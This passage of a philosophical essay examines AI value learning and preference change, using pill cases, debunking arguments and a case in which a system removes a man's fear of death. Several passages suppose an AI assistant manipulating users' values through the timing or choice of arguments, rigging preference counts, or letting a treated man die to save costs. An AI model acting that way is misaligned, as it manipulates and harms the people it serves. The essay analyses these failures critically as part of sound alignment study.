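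Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change...*, tests this argument by replacing the pill with further thought. Suppose that if Faith considered the decision a little longer, she would come to prefer staying a pilot. She would learn nothing new, but the idea would start to appeal to her. Her new desire would depend on her choice to keep thinking, just as it depended on the pill in the original case. Dorsey's principle therefore implies that she should stop thinking and sign up for the tests, which seems wrong.

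Heathwood suspects that the original example also draws on a dislike of mind-altering drugs, how long Faith has held her ambition, and the feeling that going to space is a greater achievement. He gives another example without these factors, in which a man called Riesen can paint his house white or gray. Riesen prefers white now, but would prefer gray if he thought about it longer, and would be permanently happy with either. It doesn't seem to matter whether he picks white now or keeps thinking. Heathwood concludes that changing one's desires to fit the world can be just as reasonable as changing the world to fit them.

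The paint example is convincing because Riesen has only a mild preference at stake, whereas Faith would be giving up something that has shaped her life. Dorsey similarly doubts that a whim represents a person's values if the person would just as soon be rid of it as satisfy it. So both philosophers could accept the pill for Riesen and still disagree about Faith.

Heathwood's version of the case shows that a ban on preferences created by a choice is too broad, because reflection creates preferences too. But it also shows how much control an adviser could have by choosing when to ask. An AI assistant that can predict when Riesen will change his mind can get him to choose a white house by asking now or a gray one by asking tomorrow, and he will sincerely endorse either.

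### A pill that replaces attachments

Richard Arneson gives a harder case in *Desire Formation and Human Good* (2006). He imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would remove these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. These are easier to get, so more of his desires would be satisfied over his lifetime. Many people feel that he would be worse off for taking it. Arneson disagrees, and says that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake.

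One defence of the pill is that people often misjudge their own good. A man who dreads moving to a new city, for example, may underestimate how much he will enjoy it. But his mistake would be to neglect tastes he already has. Arneson will love sermons only if he takes the pill, so if he refuses it, he doesn't neglect any desire he has or will have.

Another response is that the pill changes a person's identity so much that somebody else gets the benefits. This fits Arneson's case, where almost everything he cares about disappears. It works less well for a pill that ends only his love for Sam. He would clearly survive that, with his memories, temperament and love of cycling intact, but he could still have strong reasons to refuse the pill.

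A more general argument for refusing the pill is that we should help people satisfy the preferences they have, and that creating new preferences and satisfying them is not a benefit. On this view, the pleasure of watching television after the pill can't make up for the loss of Sam. Someone suffering from unrequited love could still take a pill to end it, because they already want to be less miserable. The view is harder to apply to children, because most of their later interests don't exist yet. Its defenders can answer that a child who would enjoy music has that disposition before the first lesson. This is often true, but it brings back the difficulty of telling a discovered taste from a new one.

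An example in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* shows why adding up satisfied desires is a mistake. Someone offers to inject you with a drug that is neither pleasant nor painful, but will make you wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose. You will always have plenty. You would satisfy a strong desire every day, so the total would keep growing, but few people would accept the offer. One solution is to count only preferences about one's life as a whole, since most people would prefer a life without the addiction. This solution would not work if a system could change those broader preferences too.

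Rosa Terlazzo's *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017) explains why people disagree about such cases. An adaptive preference is one that someone forms because their options are limited. Consider a girl who can't go to school and grows up to value a domestic life above any career. Terlazzo argues that the same preference can be bad for her when judged from before the change and good for her when judged from after it. The girl would have done better to become someone with an education. But now that she is forty and wants the life she has, that life may be better for her than a career she doesn't want. Terlazzo argues that this holds on most accounts of well-being, including those that don't depend only on desires.

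Her position lets people condemn the closed school without telling the woman that her life is worthless. It also gives a value learner two separate tasks, to avoid narrowing people's preferences and to respect preferences that someone has already narrowed. A system with only the second task could manipulate people once and then fulfill that task by serving their new preferences.

### Whether reflection has one end point

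All of these tests are harder to apply because reflection doesn't always lead a person to the same conclusions. Suppose a woman who cares about both tradition and happiness reads two persuasive books. The first teaches her to distrust clever arguments against old customs, and the second teaches her to judge every custom by whether it makes people happier. If she reads them in that order, she may dismiss the second as one of those clever arguments. If she starts with the second, the first may look like an excuse for needless misery. The values she ends up endorsing could therefore depend on which book she read first.

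CEV's output depends on the path the system chooses for people's imagined development, including what they learn first, whom they talk to and when they stop. A system with any goals of its own could choose a path that leads people to values that suit those goals, much as the child in Armstrong and colleagues' example could settle on a career by choosing which parent to ask.

Joe Carlsmith, in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), examines the view that what a person should do depends on what an idealised version of them would want. Different ways of idealising someone may lead to different values. The person could use the method they would choose on reflection, but different kinds of reflection might lead to different choices. If they choose a method using their present attitudes instead, those attitudes have the final authority, even though idealising was meant to improve on them.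 Carlsmith thinks people can still learn a great deal by imagining what wiser versions of themselves would say, but that at some point they have to make a choice that no hypothetical self has made for them.

Yudkowsky anticipated some of this. He used the term "spread" for cases where an extrapolation could go in many directions, and wanted the system to hold back in those cases. That would prevent the system from acting on an arbitrary path, as long as it could tell how many other paths there were. Holding back might also leave it with very little to do on the questions where people most want guidance.

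Even if people agree on a method, it may be impossible to carry out. Cultures seem to behave like the weather, in that tiny differences can grow until they change the whole outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that an error in a model of a culture triples every decade. An error of one part in a million would then make the forecast useless after about 126 years, and making the starting data a thousand times more accurate would add only another 63. The forecast would also have to include everything that AI systems discover and do in that time, and simulating those systems accurately could take as much computing power as running them.

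One reply to the objection from chaos is that a system could estimate the range of values people might hold in 2200, even if it couldn't predict which ones they would hold, just as climate is easier to predict than weather. It could then act on what most of that range had in common. This would help if the range were narrow, but if the predictions split into two groups with opposite values, an average could be something that neither group would endorse. The objection also applies mainly to the part of CEV about growing up together, since working out what Fred would want if he knew where the diamond was doesn't require predicting history.

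### When an argument changes someone's values

People usually regard persuasion by a good argument as the model of acceptable change. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine evolutionary debunking arguments, which could change values about as much as Arneson's pill. According to these arguments, natural selection shaped some or all of our values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not it was morally true, so we have no good reason to trust those values.

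Dale and Saad explain debunking arguments with another pill example. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you have lost your reason for holding it. In debunking arguments about values, evolution takes the place of the pill. These arguments show only that a value's origin gives it no support, not that the value is wrong.

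Some of these arguments target particular values. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines self-interested values but not impartial concern for everyone. A father who accepted this argument and extended it to his special concern for his own children might conclude that he should give them no more weight than strangers. The argument would then have done something close to what Arneson's pill does to attachments.

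It might still matter that he changed his mind by thinking. He could check each premise, ask his friends what was wrong with the argument, and reject it. He could notice that the same reasoning might discredit many of his other beliefs, a common objection to debunking. A drug gives him none of these opportunities. If the argument is sound, he has also learned something about his old values, whereas the man who swallows Arneson's pill has learned nothing about Sam.

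But a sound debunking argument takes away support for old values without supplying new ones. The father still has to decide what to care about instead, and evolution presumably shaped whatever he uses to decide. Dale and Saad describe a version of the argument that covers all human values. If it succeeded, nobody could even choose a method of reflection without relying on values the argument had undermined.

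Dale and Saad show that learning where a value came from can undermine reflective endorsement of it even if values don't aim at independent truths. People don't abandon table manners when they learn that other societies have different ones, because they never thought manners described facts outside human attitudes. If moral values are similar, learning their origins needn't discredit them, but it still can. Suppose morality consists of whatever people would accept after fully informed reflection, and someone believes that wasting food is always wrong. If she would drop that belief on learning how it evolved, then it is already mistaken by her own standard. The history of a value can therefore affect what CEV or Lewis's procedure would recommend, even if there are no moral facts beyond human attitudes.

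Sound arguments can also be used to steer someone's values. Dale and Saad warn that an AI system could seek out debunking arguments in order to change its own values to ones that are easier to satisfy. They add that even if it responded acceptably to each argument, a long sequence of them could leave it with unacceptable values. An assistant could do the same to its user by presenting only arguments against attachments that are hard to satisfy, such as a wish to live near ageing parents, and never mentioning that similar arguments apply to the user's love of television. Even if every argument were sound and the user understood them all, the assistant's choice of topics would have determined which values the user kept.

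A sound argument counts in favour of the change in values it produces, but it doesn't settle whether the change is legitimate. A person has much better grounds for endorsing the new values after hearing the best replies to the argument and seeing the new values put to the same test as the old ones. People rarely get that far, and being convinced is poor evidence that they have, since false claims can be persuasive too.

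Dale and Saad recommend that powerful AI systems err on the side of changing too little in response to debunking arguments, because a bad response could make a safe system dangerous, while a good one wouldn't make a dangerous system safe. They compare humanity to a child with a long life ahead, who can make many mistakes as long as none of them destroys the child's future. Some of the values open to debunking arguments, such as indifference to the suffering of other species, may be worth giving up, and this caution would delay that. Dale and Saad accept the delay on the condition that people can still correct the system later.

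## Removing the fear of death

Suppose an AI system has the task of satisfying people's preferences, and it serves a man who is afraid of dying. The system can keep him alive for many more decades with expensive medical care, or it can give him a cheap treatment that removes his fear, so that he no longer objects to dying sooner. If he then dies early, the system hasn't frustrated any preference he has at the time.

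### An early version of the case

A commenter on the online forum LessWrong raised a version of this case without AI in *Open thread, July 23-29, 2013* (2013). The commenter asked what was wrong with a webcomic's solution to the shortness of human life, which was to change people so that death no longer caused them fear or anguish. People would keep roughly the same personality and care about the same things. The commenter pointed out that this would be cheaper and easier than making people live longer.

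One reply compared removing the fear of death to lobotomizing a student who is worried about an exam. The student wouldn't care about the exam afterwards, but would presumably refuse the operation. Another commenter would keep the dislike of dying because losing it would make an early death more likely. They argued that people can only judge such a change by their current preferences, which is the initial-preference rule applied to one's own life.

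In the AI version, somebody else chooses for the man, and the system is penalized less for the choice if he stops minding. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* has a similar example about Ben, who is starving. It seems obvious that we should feed him rather than make him want to die. But a theory that counts only satisfied preferences can't explain why, because Ben gets what he wants either way.

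Ben might try to protect himself by also wanting nobody to interfere with his wish to live. According to the paper, one could change his highest-level preference first and work down, so that he would have no objection left by the time his wish to live changed. This method fails only for a preference that refers to itself, such as a wish that nobody alter this very wish. Removing that wish would violate it, but a system that adds up satisfaction could accept one violation in return for many newly satisfied preferences.

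### What the ratings recommend

The table gives invented ratings for the man who fears death. Each row shows how one version of him rates each of the two outcomes as a whole.

| | Long life without treatment | Treatment, then an early death |
|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 30 | −60 |
| After treatment | 10 | 40 |

The initial-preference rule uses the first row, so the system keeps him alive. Another rule scores each outcome by the preferences he would have in it, much as Bykvist compares lives. Under this rule, the man who still fears death gives the long life 30, and the man who has lost the fear gives the early death 40. The system therefore gives him the treatment and lets him die.

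If the treated man's ratings were half as large, he would rate the outcomes 5 and 20. He would still prefer the early death, but the rule would now compare 30 with 20 and recommend the long life. As with the garden and statue scores, the recommendation depends on the units.

The treatment is harder to justify if we take a weighted average of the ratings he would give with and without it, as Pettigrew suggests for past and future selves. With equal weights, the long life averages 20 and the early death −10. The treatment scores higher only if the untreated man's ratings get less than a quarter of the weight, or less than a seventh if the treated man's ratings are halved.

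Reflective endorsement doesn't settle the choice either, because each version of him could think carefully and still endorse the outcome he prefers.

The initial-preference rule protects him only because he was afraid at the start. If he had been born without the fear, or had already lost it, the rule would use the second row and recommend the early death by 40 to 10, even if a short course of therapy could give him a wish to live. ParetoUD, the rule that allows influence only if every possible version of the person accepts it, would block both the treatment for the fearful man and the therapy for the fearless one. Two people with the same possible futures would therefore get opposite outcomes, depending on whether they feared death at the start.

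### Dread, love of life and beliefs about death

The ratings in the table assume that the man loses his wish to live along with his fear. In *My attitude towards death* (2022), the AI researcher Richard Ngo separates these two reasons for avoiding death. He felt the fear strongly in primary school, and it had little to do with missing out on anything in particular. Loving life, by contrast, means wanting more of the happiness and other good things it brings.

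If the treatment removed only the dread, the man would still want to live. Before treatment, he might rate a long life free of dread at 45 and treatment followed by an early death at −60. Afterwards, he might rate them at 50 and −50. He would want the treatment and the long life both before and after being treated. The system would save nothing on his medical care, because he would object to an early death as much as most people do.

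So the conflict in the original case comes from removing his preference to go on living. A system that reported only that it had "removed his fear of death" could be describing either treatment.

It isn't clear that anyone could remove only the dread. A commenter in the 2013 thread compared the idea to giving someone a billion dollars while leaving their wealth unchanged. If a woman loves her children and knows that death will separate her from them, she will fear death because she fears losing them. To stop the fear from returning, the treatment might have to weaken her love for them. The person who raised the question doubted that everyone with a limited lifespan must fear death, and could think of several counterexamples.

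Some people seem to want to keep living even though they feel no dread of death. One reader of Ngo's essay expected to be dead within a few decades and would rather not be, but regarded this as just a fact about the world, so the wish to live doesn't always depend on fear. But someone who has never felt that fear may be a poor guide to what would happen if a person who relies on it lost it.

Ngo says most of his long-term motivation for avoiding death comes from fear. His other goals don't extend easily over centuries, since it is hard to imagine what a successful career would look like after a thousand years. He would like excitement about the future to replace the fear, as long as he still tried hard to avoid death. If a system removed the fear before that excitement had developed, someone like him might be left with very little wish to live.

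The case for treating dread may also be stronger if people live longer. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that the fear of death would dominate radically longer lives. For example, an activity with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone shortens expected life by about a day and a half for a person with 40 years left, but by about 33 days for a person with 900 years left. Bhattacharya and Simpson (2014), in *Life in Over-abundance*, reply that Agar relies on doubtful assumptions about how rationally people respond to risk, and that such fears probably wouldn't dominate people's lives even if those assumptions were correct. If the fears did dominate, a treatment for dread could make a long life better, rather than make a short one acceptable.

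Removing the preference to live is different because it can make a person's other attachments easier to give up. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* argues that a pill like Arneson's could be worse for a person who wants to honour their current attachments, even if it raised their lifetime well-being. The same argument applies to the frightened man if he wants to live for his daughter. The treatment may make him calmer, but if he no longer minds leaving her, it has taken away part of the attachment he was trying to protect.

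A third possibility is to change what he believes about death. Another reader of Ngo's essay described imagining an endless void and feeling panic and cold hands. Someone replied that nobody experiences the void, and that it had lasted for billions of years before the reader was born. If the panic came from imagining being trapped in the dark, this reply corrects a mistake. Correcting it is like telling Fred which box holds the diamond, so the system needn't count it as a change in preferences.

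The reader accepted the point about the time before birth and was still afraid. The future felt different because it seemed open to influence and because much of the meaning in the reader's life lay there. So the false picture caused at most part of the fear, and the rest came from the prospect of losing something the reader cared about. A system that assumed correcting the picture would remove the fear could have predicted the wrong result.

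False beliefs can be just as calming as true ones. If the system convinced the man that he would wake up in paradise, he might stop objecting to an early death without any change in what he ultimately wanted. His new choice would then be a poor guide to his preferences, for the same reason that Fred's request for the wrong box was. The system would need to know whether the belief was true, and people disagree about whether there is an afterlife and what it is like.

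### Correcting a mistake or changing a value

Ngo notes that some people who feared death for years have lost the fear through meditation, drugs or philosophical argument, usually by changing how they think about personal identity. He asks whether this is more like learning a fact or acquiring a new value. If it is like learning a fact, many people may fear death by mistake. If it is a change of values, death may be terrible by some people's values but mostly acceptable by the values of other people who are psychologically similar. Ngo finds both conclusions strange, and he doesn't think there is a sharp line between the two kinds of change.

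His own example is the idea that a single thread of experience makes someone the same person over time, and that they die if the thread breaks. He thinks duplication cases count strongly against this. If a machine made two identical copies of him, he believes there would be no fact about which one was really him. Someone convinced by this might worry less about the thread breaking and care more about whether somebody similar enough to them survived.

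This would be a correction if the person had always cared about survival and had only been wrong about what it involves. But someone could accept every fact about duplicates and still care about their own thread. Ngo is cautious because he doesn't fully understand how these ideas work in a universe with many copies of him. If someone could copy his mind into a computer, he would strongly prefer a method that left the original intact.

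In an earlier essay, *Is death bad?*, Ngo considers Derek Parfit's view that personal identity comes in degrees. On this view, a man of 25 is the same person as his 80-year-old self only to a small extent, so he might regard his death at 80 much as he regards the death of somebody similar to him, as sad but not terrifying. Ngo replies that this gives little comfort to a man who is already 80. It comforts the young man only because it implies that he will mostly have ceased to exist by then, which could just as well make him more worried about ageing.

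The philosopher Epicurus gave the best-known argument that fearing death is a mistake. In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, he held that everything good or bad for us depends on what we can feel, and that the dead feel nothing. Death hasn't come while we exist, and we no longer exist once it has, so he concluded that it can't be bad for anybody and that fearing it makes no sense.

If death can't be bad for someone who no longer exists, it can't be good for them either. The treated man's rating of 40 therefore can't measure a benefit of being dead, although it might reflect how calm he is beforehand. An Epicurean has a good reason to relieve the man's dread, because he feels it, but has no reason based on the man's own interests to make him die sooner. The weakness of this position is that an Epicurean also can't object on the man's behalf if the system lets him die painlessly to save money.

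Thomas Nagel, in his essay *Death* (1970), replied that death is bad because it deprives people of the life they would otherwise have had. He argued that something can be bad for a person who never feels it, as when a man's friends betray him and he never finds out. He also answered the point about the time before birth. A person who dies at forty could have lived longer, but nobody could have been born much earlier, because a child born much earlier would have been somebody else.

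One of Nagel's examples is similar to the case of the treated man. An intelligent adult suffers a brain injury that leaves him like a contented infant, and his carers satisfy every desire he still has. He doesn't mind his condition, yet most people think something terrible has happened to him. Nagel explains this by looking at the adult he was and the life he could have had.

On Nagel's account, the treated man loses as much as anyone else by dying early if the years ahead of him would have been good, even though he is indifferent to the loss. The treatment could reduce the loss by making those years less valuable to him, for instance by ending his love for his family, but then it would already have deprived him of something.

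Nagel's argument doesn't show that anyone should dread death. A person can regard an early death as a great loss and try to avoid it without dreading it. So a follower of Nagel and a follower of Epicurus could both approve of a treatment that removes only the dread, but they would disagree about whether it mattered to the man that he then died early.

Some arguments that death is bad depend on people fearing it. *The badness of death in different metaethical theories* tries to derive the badness of death from many theories of what moral claims are. Under emotivism, which treats moral claims as expressions of emotion, calling death unacceptable expresses fear of it. The essay's argument from one version of ethical naturalism starts from the pain that this fear causes. Both arguments would no longer apply to people who had stopped fearing death. Other arguments in the essay, such as the claim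 that death destroys everything else a person might value, would be unaffected.

A comment under the essay warns that if an AI system aggregates human values and most people favour death, death will continue. It therefore matters when the system counts people's preferences and who has tried to change them beforehand. If the system itself can persuade or treat people before the count, the process is riggable.

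How the man loses his fear may matter as well. Yudkowsky says in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* that an outside manipulator's involvement can change how he values an outcome, even if everything else is the same and nobody notices. On this view, it would be worse for a system to remove the man's fear secretly than for him to lose it through years of meditation. The ratings in the table can't show this difference unless the designer treats the two histories as separate outcomes.

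Why death is bad also affects how wrong it would be to kill the man after treating him. McMahan's *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing* assumes that, in most cases, how wrong a killing is depends on how bad the death is for the victim. If death is bad only because it frustrates a wish to live, killing the man would be less wrong once he had lost that wish. On this view, a system could make a killing less wrong by first removing the victim's wish to live. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to reject the view, or to count the treatment as part of the wrong.

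### The dead give no feedback

A system that learns from ratings gets none from people who have died, so the effect of a death on its results depends on how it combines the remaining ratings. Suppose two people rate their satisfaction 10 and 2, and the second one dies. The total falls from 12 to 10, but the average rises from 6 to 10. A company that tracked only average satisfaction would see an improvement, even though nobody had become more satisfied.

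The company could keep the dead person in the average with a score of zero, so the average would fall from 6 to 5. But this works only if zero means the same as being dead, and most rating scales have no such point. If the company subtracted 5 from every score, the two people would have 5 and −3, and the total would rise from 2 to 5 when the second person died. Shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change which outcome scores best when the same people are alive in every outcome, so a designer could easily overlook the problem until the system's choices affected who survived.

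The same choice arises within one life. Suppose the frightened man would live 40 more years at 5 points a year without treatment, or 10 years at 9 points a year with it. The longer life has the higher total, 200 points to 90, but the shorter one has the higher yearly average. A real-time rule that adds up yearly scores would choose the longer life, but in the earlier table the treatment won when each outcome was scored by the preferences he would have in it. The results differ because the score of 40 in the table was his rating of the whole outcome, while a yearly total adds no points after he dies.

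But adding up yearly scores doesn't always protect people. If the man's dread were so bad that each year he lived untreated scored −1, every such year would lower the total. The system could get a higher total by relieving his dread or by letting him die, and its choice would depend on the resources each option required.

The initial-preference rule avoids some of this because it can use a rating that the man gave while he was alive. His −60 for an early death still counts after he dies. This requires the designer to ask people about their deaths in advance and keep the answers, since monthly satisfaction ratings won't include that information.

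### Patients who lost some of their fear

Some patients have lost part of their fear of death after treatment, but nobody has tested a treatment that makes healthy people indifferent to dying. The best evidence comes from trials of psilocybin, the active ingredient in magic mushrooms, for people with cancer.

*Psilocybin produces substantial and sustained decreases in depression and anxiety in patients with life-threatening cancer* (Griffiths et al., 2016) studied 51 patients who had symptoms of depression or anxiety. Each patient took a high dose of psilocybin and a very low dose, meant to act like a placebo, in either order, about five weeks apart. The high dose reduced depression, general anxiety and anxiety about death, and increased patients' quality of life and their sense that life had meaning. Six months later, about 80% still showed clinically significant improvements in depression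 and anxiety.

In a New York trial published the same year, Ross and colleagues gave 29 patients psilocybin and the vitamin niacin in separate sessions, alongside psychotherapy. Psilocybin reduced anxiety, depression and hopelessness, and patients had better attitudes towards death at the six-and-a-half-month follow-up.

The little evidence there is suggests that losing the fear of death does not generally weaken the wish to live. If it did, we would expect some of these patients to become more willing to die. In 2021, Ross and colleagues published a further analysis of the 11 patients in their trial who had elevated suicidal thinking at the start. These patients' suicidal thoughts had decreased within eight hours of taking psilocybin and were still less common six and a half months later.

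These results don't isolate the effect of losing the fear of death. The patients also became less depressed, which could have strengthened their wish to live even if their reduced fear had weakened it. Suicidal thinking is only a rough measure of whether someone would accept an earlier death, since a patient could stop thinking about suicide and still decline another round of chemotherapy. Most people can tell whether they have taken a high dose of a psychedelic, so their expectations may have exaggerated the benefits. By the later follow-ups, every patient had received psilocybin, so there was no untreated group for comparison.

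The trials leave Ngo's question open too, because anxiety scores can't show why a patient's fear decreased. In both trials, patients who had stronger mystical experiences during the session tended to improve more. Such an experience might help a patient see that the fear was based on a confused picture of death, give the patient a comforting but false belief, or make death matter less without changing any belief.

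In *On being ready to die*, Seliger, a writer receiving end-of-life care, says that psychedelics eased his fear of death in advance. The essay's full title adds that he can now swallow ice cream. He is only one patient, but his interest in eating again doesn't suggest that losing the fear had made him indifferent to living.

Helping people accept death is easier to defend when they are dying anyway. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* considers the principle that we should satisfy people's existing preferences if possible, and change them only if not. This would allow a doctor to ease an incurable patient's dread, but would require Ben's neighbours to feed him. The paper doubts that a theory that values only the satisfaction of preferences can justify this principle, because the natural reasons for it involve autonomy.

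An AI system would also have to decide what counts as impossible. A disease that is incurable this year might be curable in ten years if the system worked on it. A system that gets equal credit for a cure and for acceptance has little reason to find out, because it can bring about acceptance now.

A woman whom researchers call S.M. has lost much more of her fear than the cancer patients. A rare genetic disease destroyed both of her amygdalae, brain structures involved in fear. In *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (2011), Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues took her to a haunted house, showed her frightening films and brought her to an exotic pet shop. She had always said that she hated snakes, but she held one with great curiosity and kept asking to touch the more dangerous ones. She also reported very little fear on questionnaires about subjects ranging from public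 speaking to death.

S.M. still felt other emotions, and nothing in these observations suggests that she wanted to die. But she was bad at keeping herself safe. The day after a man in a park held a knife to her throat, she walked past the same park. Her case suggests that losing the fear can make a person more likely to die early, even if they still want to live. The commenter who wanted to keep the dislike of dying was worried about this.

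But she hadn't lost every kind of fear. In 2013, Feinstein and colleagues had S.M. and two other patients with similar brain damage breathe air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which causes a feeling of suffocation. All three had panic attacks, compared with three of twelve healthy volunteers. So the brain can produce terror of suffocating without the amygdala, and a treatment that removed one kind of fear might leave another intact.

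A value learner that relies on behaviour would also have difficulty with S.M. Suppose a woman like her takes a shortcut that saves ten minutes and carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If the learner assumes she has weighed that risk correctly, it will conclude she values the rest of her life at no more than a million minutes, or a little under two years. It could then decide that expensive medical care isn't worth it for her, even though she only failed to notice the danger.

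## Whether additional years of life are worth less and less

A system that decides how much medical care to give someone needs to estimate what further years of life are worth to that person. Many people think each additional year adds less to the value of a life than the year before. If they are right, a system could reasonably put much more effort into giving a woman of 30 another fifty years than into giving her the hundred after that. She could make choices that seem to confirm this view because she is afraid of dying, or because she expects to be ill in old age. A system that confused these reasons would misjudge how much she wants to live.

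### A curve for further years

A simple formula makes the claim precise. Suppose that T further years of healthy life are worth

V(T) = k(1 − e^(−T/k)),

where k is a number of years that sets how quickly the value falls. The coming year is worth about 1, and a year that begins t years from now is worth about e^(−t/k). With k = 40, a year that begins 40 years from now is worth a little under 0.37. A larger k makes the decline slower, and if k is enormous, every year counts almost equally.

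| Further years | Value if every year counts equally | Value with k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8.8 |
| 25 | 25 | 18.6 |
| 60 | 60 | 31.1 |
| 120 | 120 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 40.0 |

The total can never exceed k, so with k = 40, living a thousand years instead of two hundred adds almost nothing. Other declining curves are less severe. Ngo thinks a logarithmic curve is the most realistic over very long spans, and asks who would trade ten million guaranteed years for a 10% chance of a hundred million. Going from 100 years to 200 is worth as much as going from 10 to 20 on a logarithmic curve, but less than half as much on the curve with k = 40.

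### Boredom and repeatable pleasures

The usual reason for expecting a decline is that people finish things and then repeat themselves. In *Is death bad?*, Ngo remarks that winning Olympic gold twice is probably not twice as satisfying as winning it once. He also finds it hard to imagine a career that lasts a thousand years, which suggests another reason, that many goals don't reach very far ahead. A short-term goal can recur, though. Someone who only looks forward to the coming weekend has no plans for the year 2300, but if she were alive then, she might look forward to the weekend just as much.

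Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument that a long life would run out of value, in *The Makropulos Case* (1973). The title comes from a Karel Čapek play about a woman whose father gave her an elixir of life. By Williams's count, she is 342 and stopped aging at 42. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened to her, and she is bored and cold, so she refuses another dose and dies.

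Williams explained her condition using what he called categorical desires, which give a person a reason to stay alive. A wish to finish a novel can be one, but a wish for pain relief usually isn't, because a patient can want relief for as long as he lives and still not mind dying. Williams thought that anyone who kept the same character would eventually run out of categorical desires. On his account, a life could keep its full value for centuries and then stop being worth continuing, whereas on the curve every further year adds something.

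Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, doubt that everyone would run out of things worth doing, and think three hundred years is far too soon to expect it. They suspect that Williams and his supporters imagine life as a library with a fixed number of books. But people keep writing novels, so a reader who finished every good one available today would have new ones to read, and new diseases would also keep a medical researcher busy. Fischer had earlier pointed out that although some pleasures exhaust themselves, people can keep enjoying others, such as good food and music, if they space them out. For example, the philosopher Corliss Lamont still loved drinking water after sixty-two years.

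A related worry is that people with unlimited time would never get round to anything. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that this would apply only to someone who couldn't die at all. A person immune to ageing and disease could still die in an accident, and the longevity researcher Steven Austad calculated that such people would live for 5,775 years on average. They would have less reason to hurry than we do, but they couldn't count on having time for everything.

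These replies make it unlikely that everyone would lose interest in life, but they don't show that each year is worth as much as the last. Suppose a third of a year's value comes from pleasures that never wear out, and the other two thirds fades with k = 40. Sixty further years would be worth 40.7 and 120 would be worth 65.3, so the second sixty would add 24.6. If everything faded, the second sixty would add only 6.9. Repeatable pleasures can make a long life much more valuable even though its value per year declines.

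Ngo also mentions, without giving data, that people report being happiest around their 70s. If the value of a year depends on how it feels, this would count against a decline in value. Even if the claim is true, the reports come only from people who survived to that age, and their happiness is a poor guide to how anyone would feel at 175.

1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) describes a different reply, that people could have the same desires again if they forgot they had satisfied them. Someone who had forgotten a favourite novel could enjoy discovering it again. This works less well for the things people care about most. A widow might not want to forget her first husband so that a second marriage would feel new.

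### Wanting more life when it won't make life better

MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, rejects Williams's prediction of boredom but still concludes that living longer wouldn't improve most people's lives. He thinks a healthy person can reasonably want to go on living at any age, and that this desire doesn't shrink as people get more life. But he denies that satisfying it usually adds value to a life that is already full. If Uncle Joe and Aunt Tillie both had full and happy lives, he says, the six extra years Tillie lived make no difference to how good their lives were.

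MacLean allows exceptions for achievements. Édouard Manet spent his last weeks in great pain, but he painted some remarkable pictures of flowers that added something new to his work. Rembrandt made nearly a hundred self-portraits, and finding one more wouldn't change anybody's view of him. MacLean thinks most people's last ten years are more like the extra self-portrait than Manet's flowers.

MacLean also compares a life to a two-week holiday in Spain. A third week might be pleasant but a little less so, and research on memory suggests that the traveller would then remember the whole trip as less enjoyable. He admits that he assumes, without arguing for it, that the better trip is the one remembered as better. This assumption suits holidays better than lives, because a person who has died can't look back on their life.

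A value learner could reach opposite conclusions depending on which of MacLean's two questions it asked. If it asked Tillie on every birthday whether she wanted another year, she might always say yes, and the learner would conclude that the years kept their value. If it asked her friends after the funeral how good her life had been, her last six years would hardly affect their answers, and it would conclude that those years were worth almost nothing. Her friends may be right about her life as a whole, but a system that is supposed to do what Tillie wants should go by her answers.

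MacLean accepts that wants and values can conflict in this way. Even if every citizen wanted to live to 100, he would oppose spending public money in rich countries on lengthening the normal lifespan, although he wouldn't stop anyone from living longer. He argues that some reasons for a policy, such as justice, don't come from adding up people's interests. A system that only adds up preferences can't take such reasons into account, so it would have to approve this spending if people wanted it enough.

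One objection to MacLean is that people's idea of a full life depends on how long they expect to live. American life expectancy has risen by more than thirty years since 1900. MacLean agrees that the standard changes, but says 80 years is a full life by reasonable present standards, so we have no reason to try to change the standard. Someone in 1900 could have made the same argument about a shorter life, and few people now wish it had succeeded.

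### Testing the curve with a gamble

*Is death bad?* suggests a way to measure how quickly the value of further years declines. People could choose between 25 more healthy years for certain and a gamble with a 50% chance of 60 more healthy years and a 50% chance of imminent death.

If every year counts equally, the gamble is worth half of 60 years, or 30, and beats the certain 25. With k = 40, the certain 25 years are worth about 18.6 and the gamble is worth half of 31.1, or about 15.5, so the certain option wins. The two options are equal when k is about 88. Someone who refuses the gamble therefore seems to have a k below 88, but we can't tell from the refusal how far below.

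The refusal is also consistent with curves of different shapes. In the example where a third of each year's value never fades, the certain 25 years are worth 20.7 and the gamble 20.4, so that person would refuse too. But the second sixty years are worth more than three times as much to that person as to someone for whom all of the value fades.

Ngo's own doubt about the test is that people may refuse the gamble because they dislike risk. Most people would rather have £25 for certain than a coin toss for £60, though few would say that the sixtieth pound buys less than the first. They may dislike the toss itself, or the regret they would feel after losing. The learner receives the same data whatever the reason for the refusal.

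### When fear looks like diminishing value

Fear of death can affect the result more directly, because one of the gamble's outcomes is imminent death. In a constructed example, a man values every healthy year at one point but dreads imminent death so much that he assigns it minus 12 points. A gamble with equal chances of 60 healthy years and imminent death is worth 24 points to him (half of 60 minus half of 12), so he takes the certain 25 years. If a treatment removes only his dread, the gamble is worth 30 points and he accepts it.

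| Person | 25 years for certain | The gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values every year equally | 25 | 30 | Gamble |
| Later years fade with k = 40 | 18.6 | 15.5 | Certain years |
| Values every year equally, dreads imminent death | 25 | 24 | Certain years |
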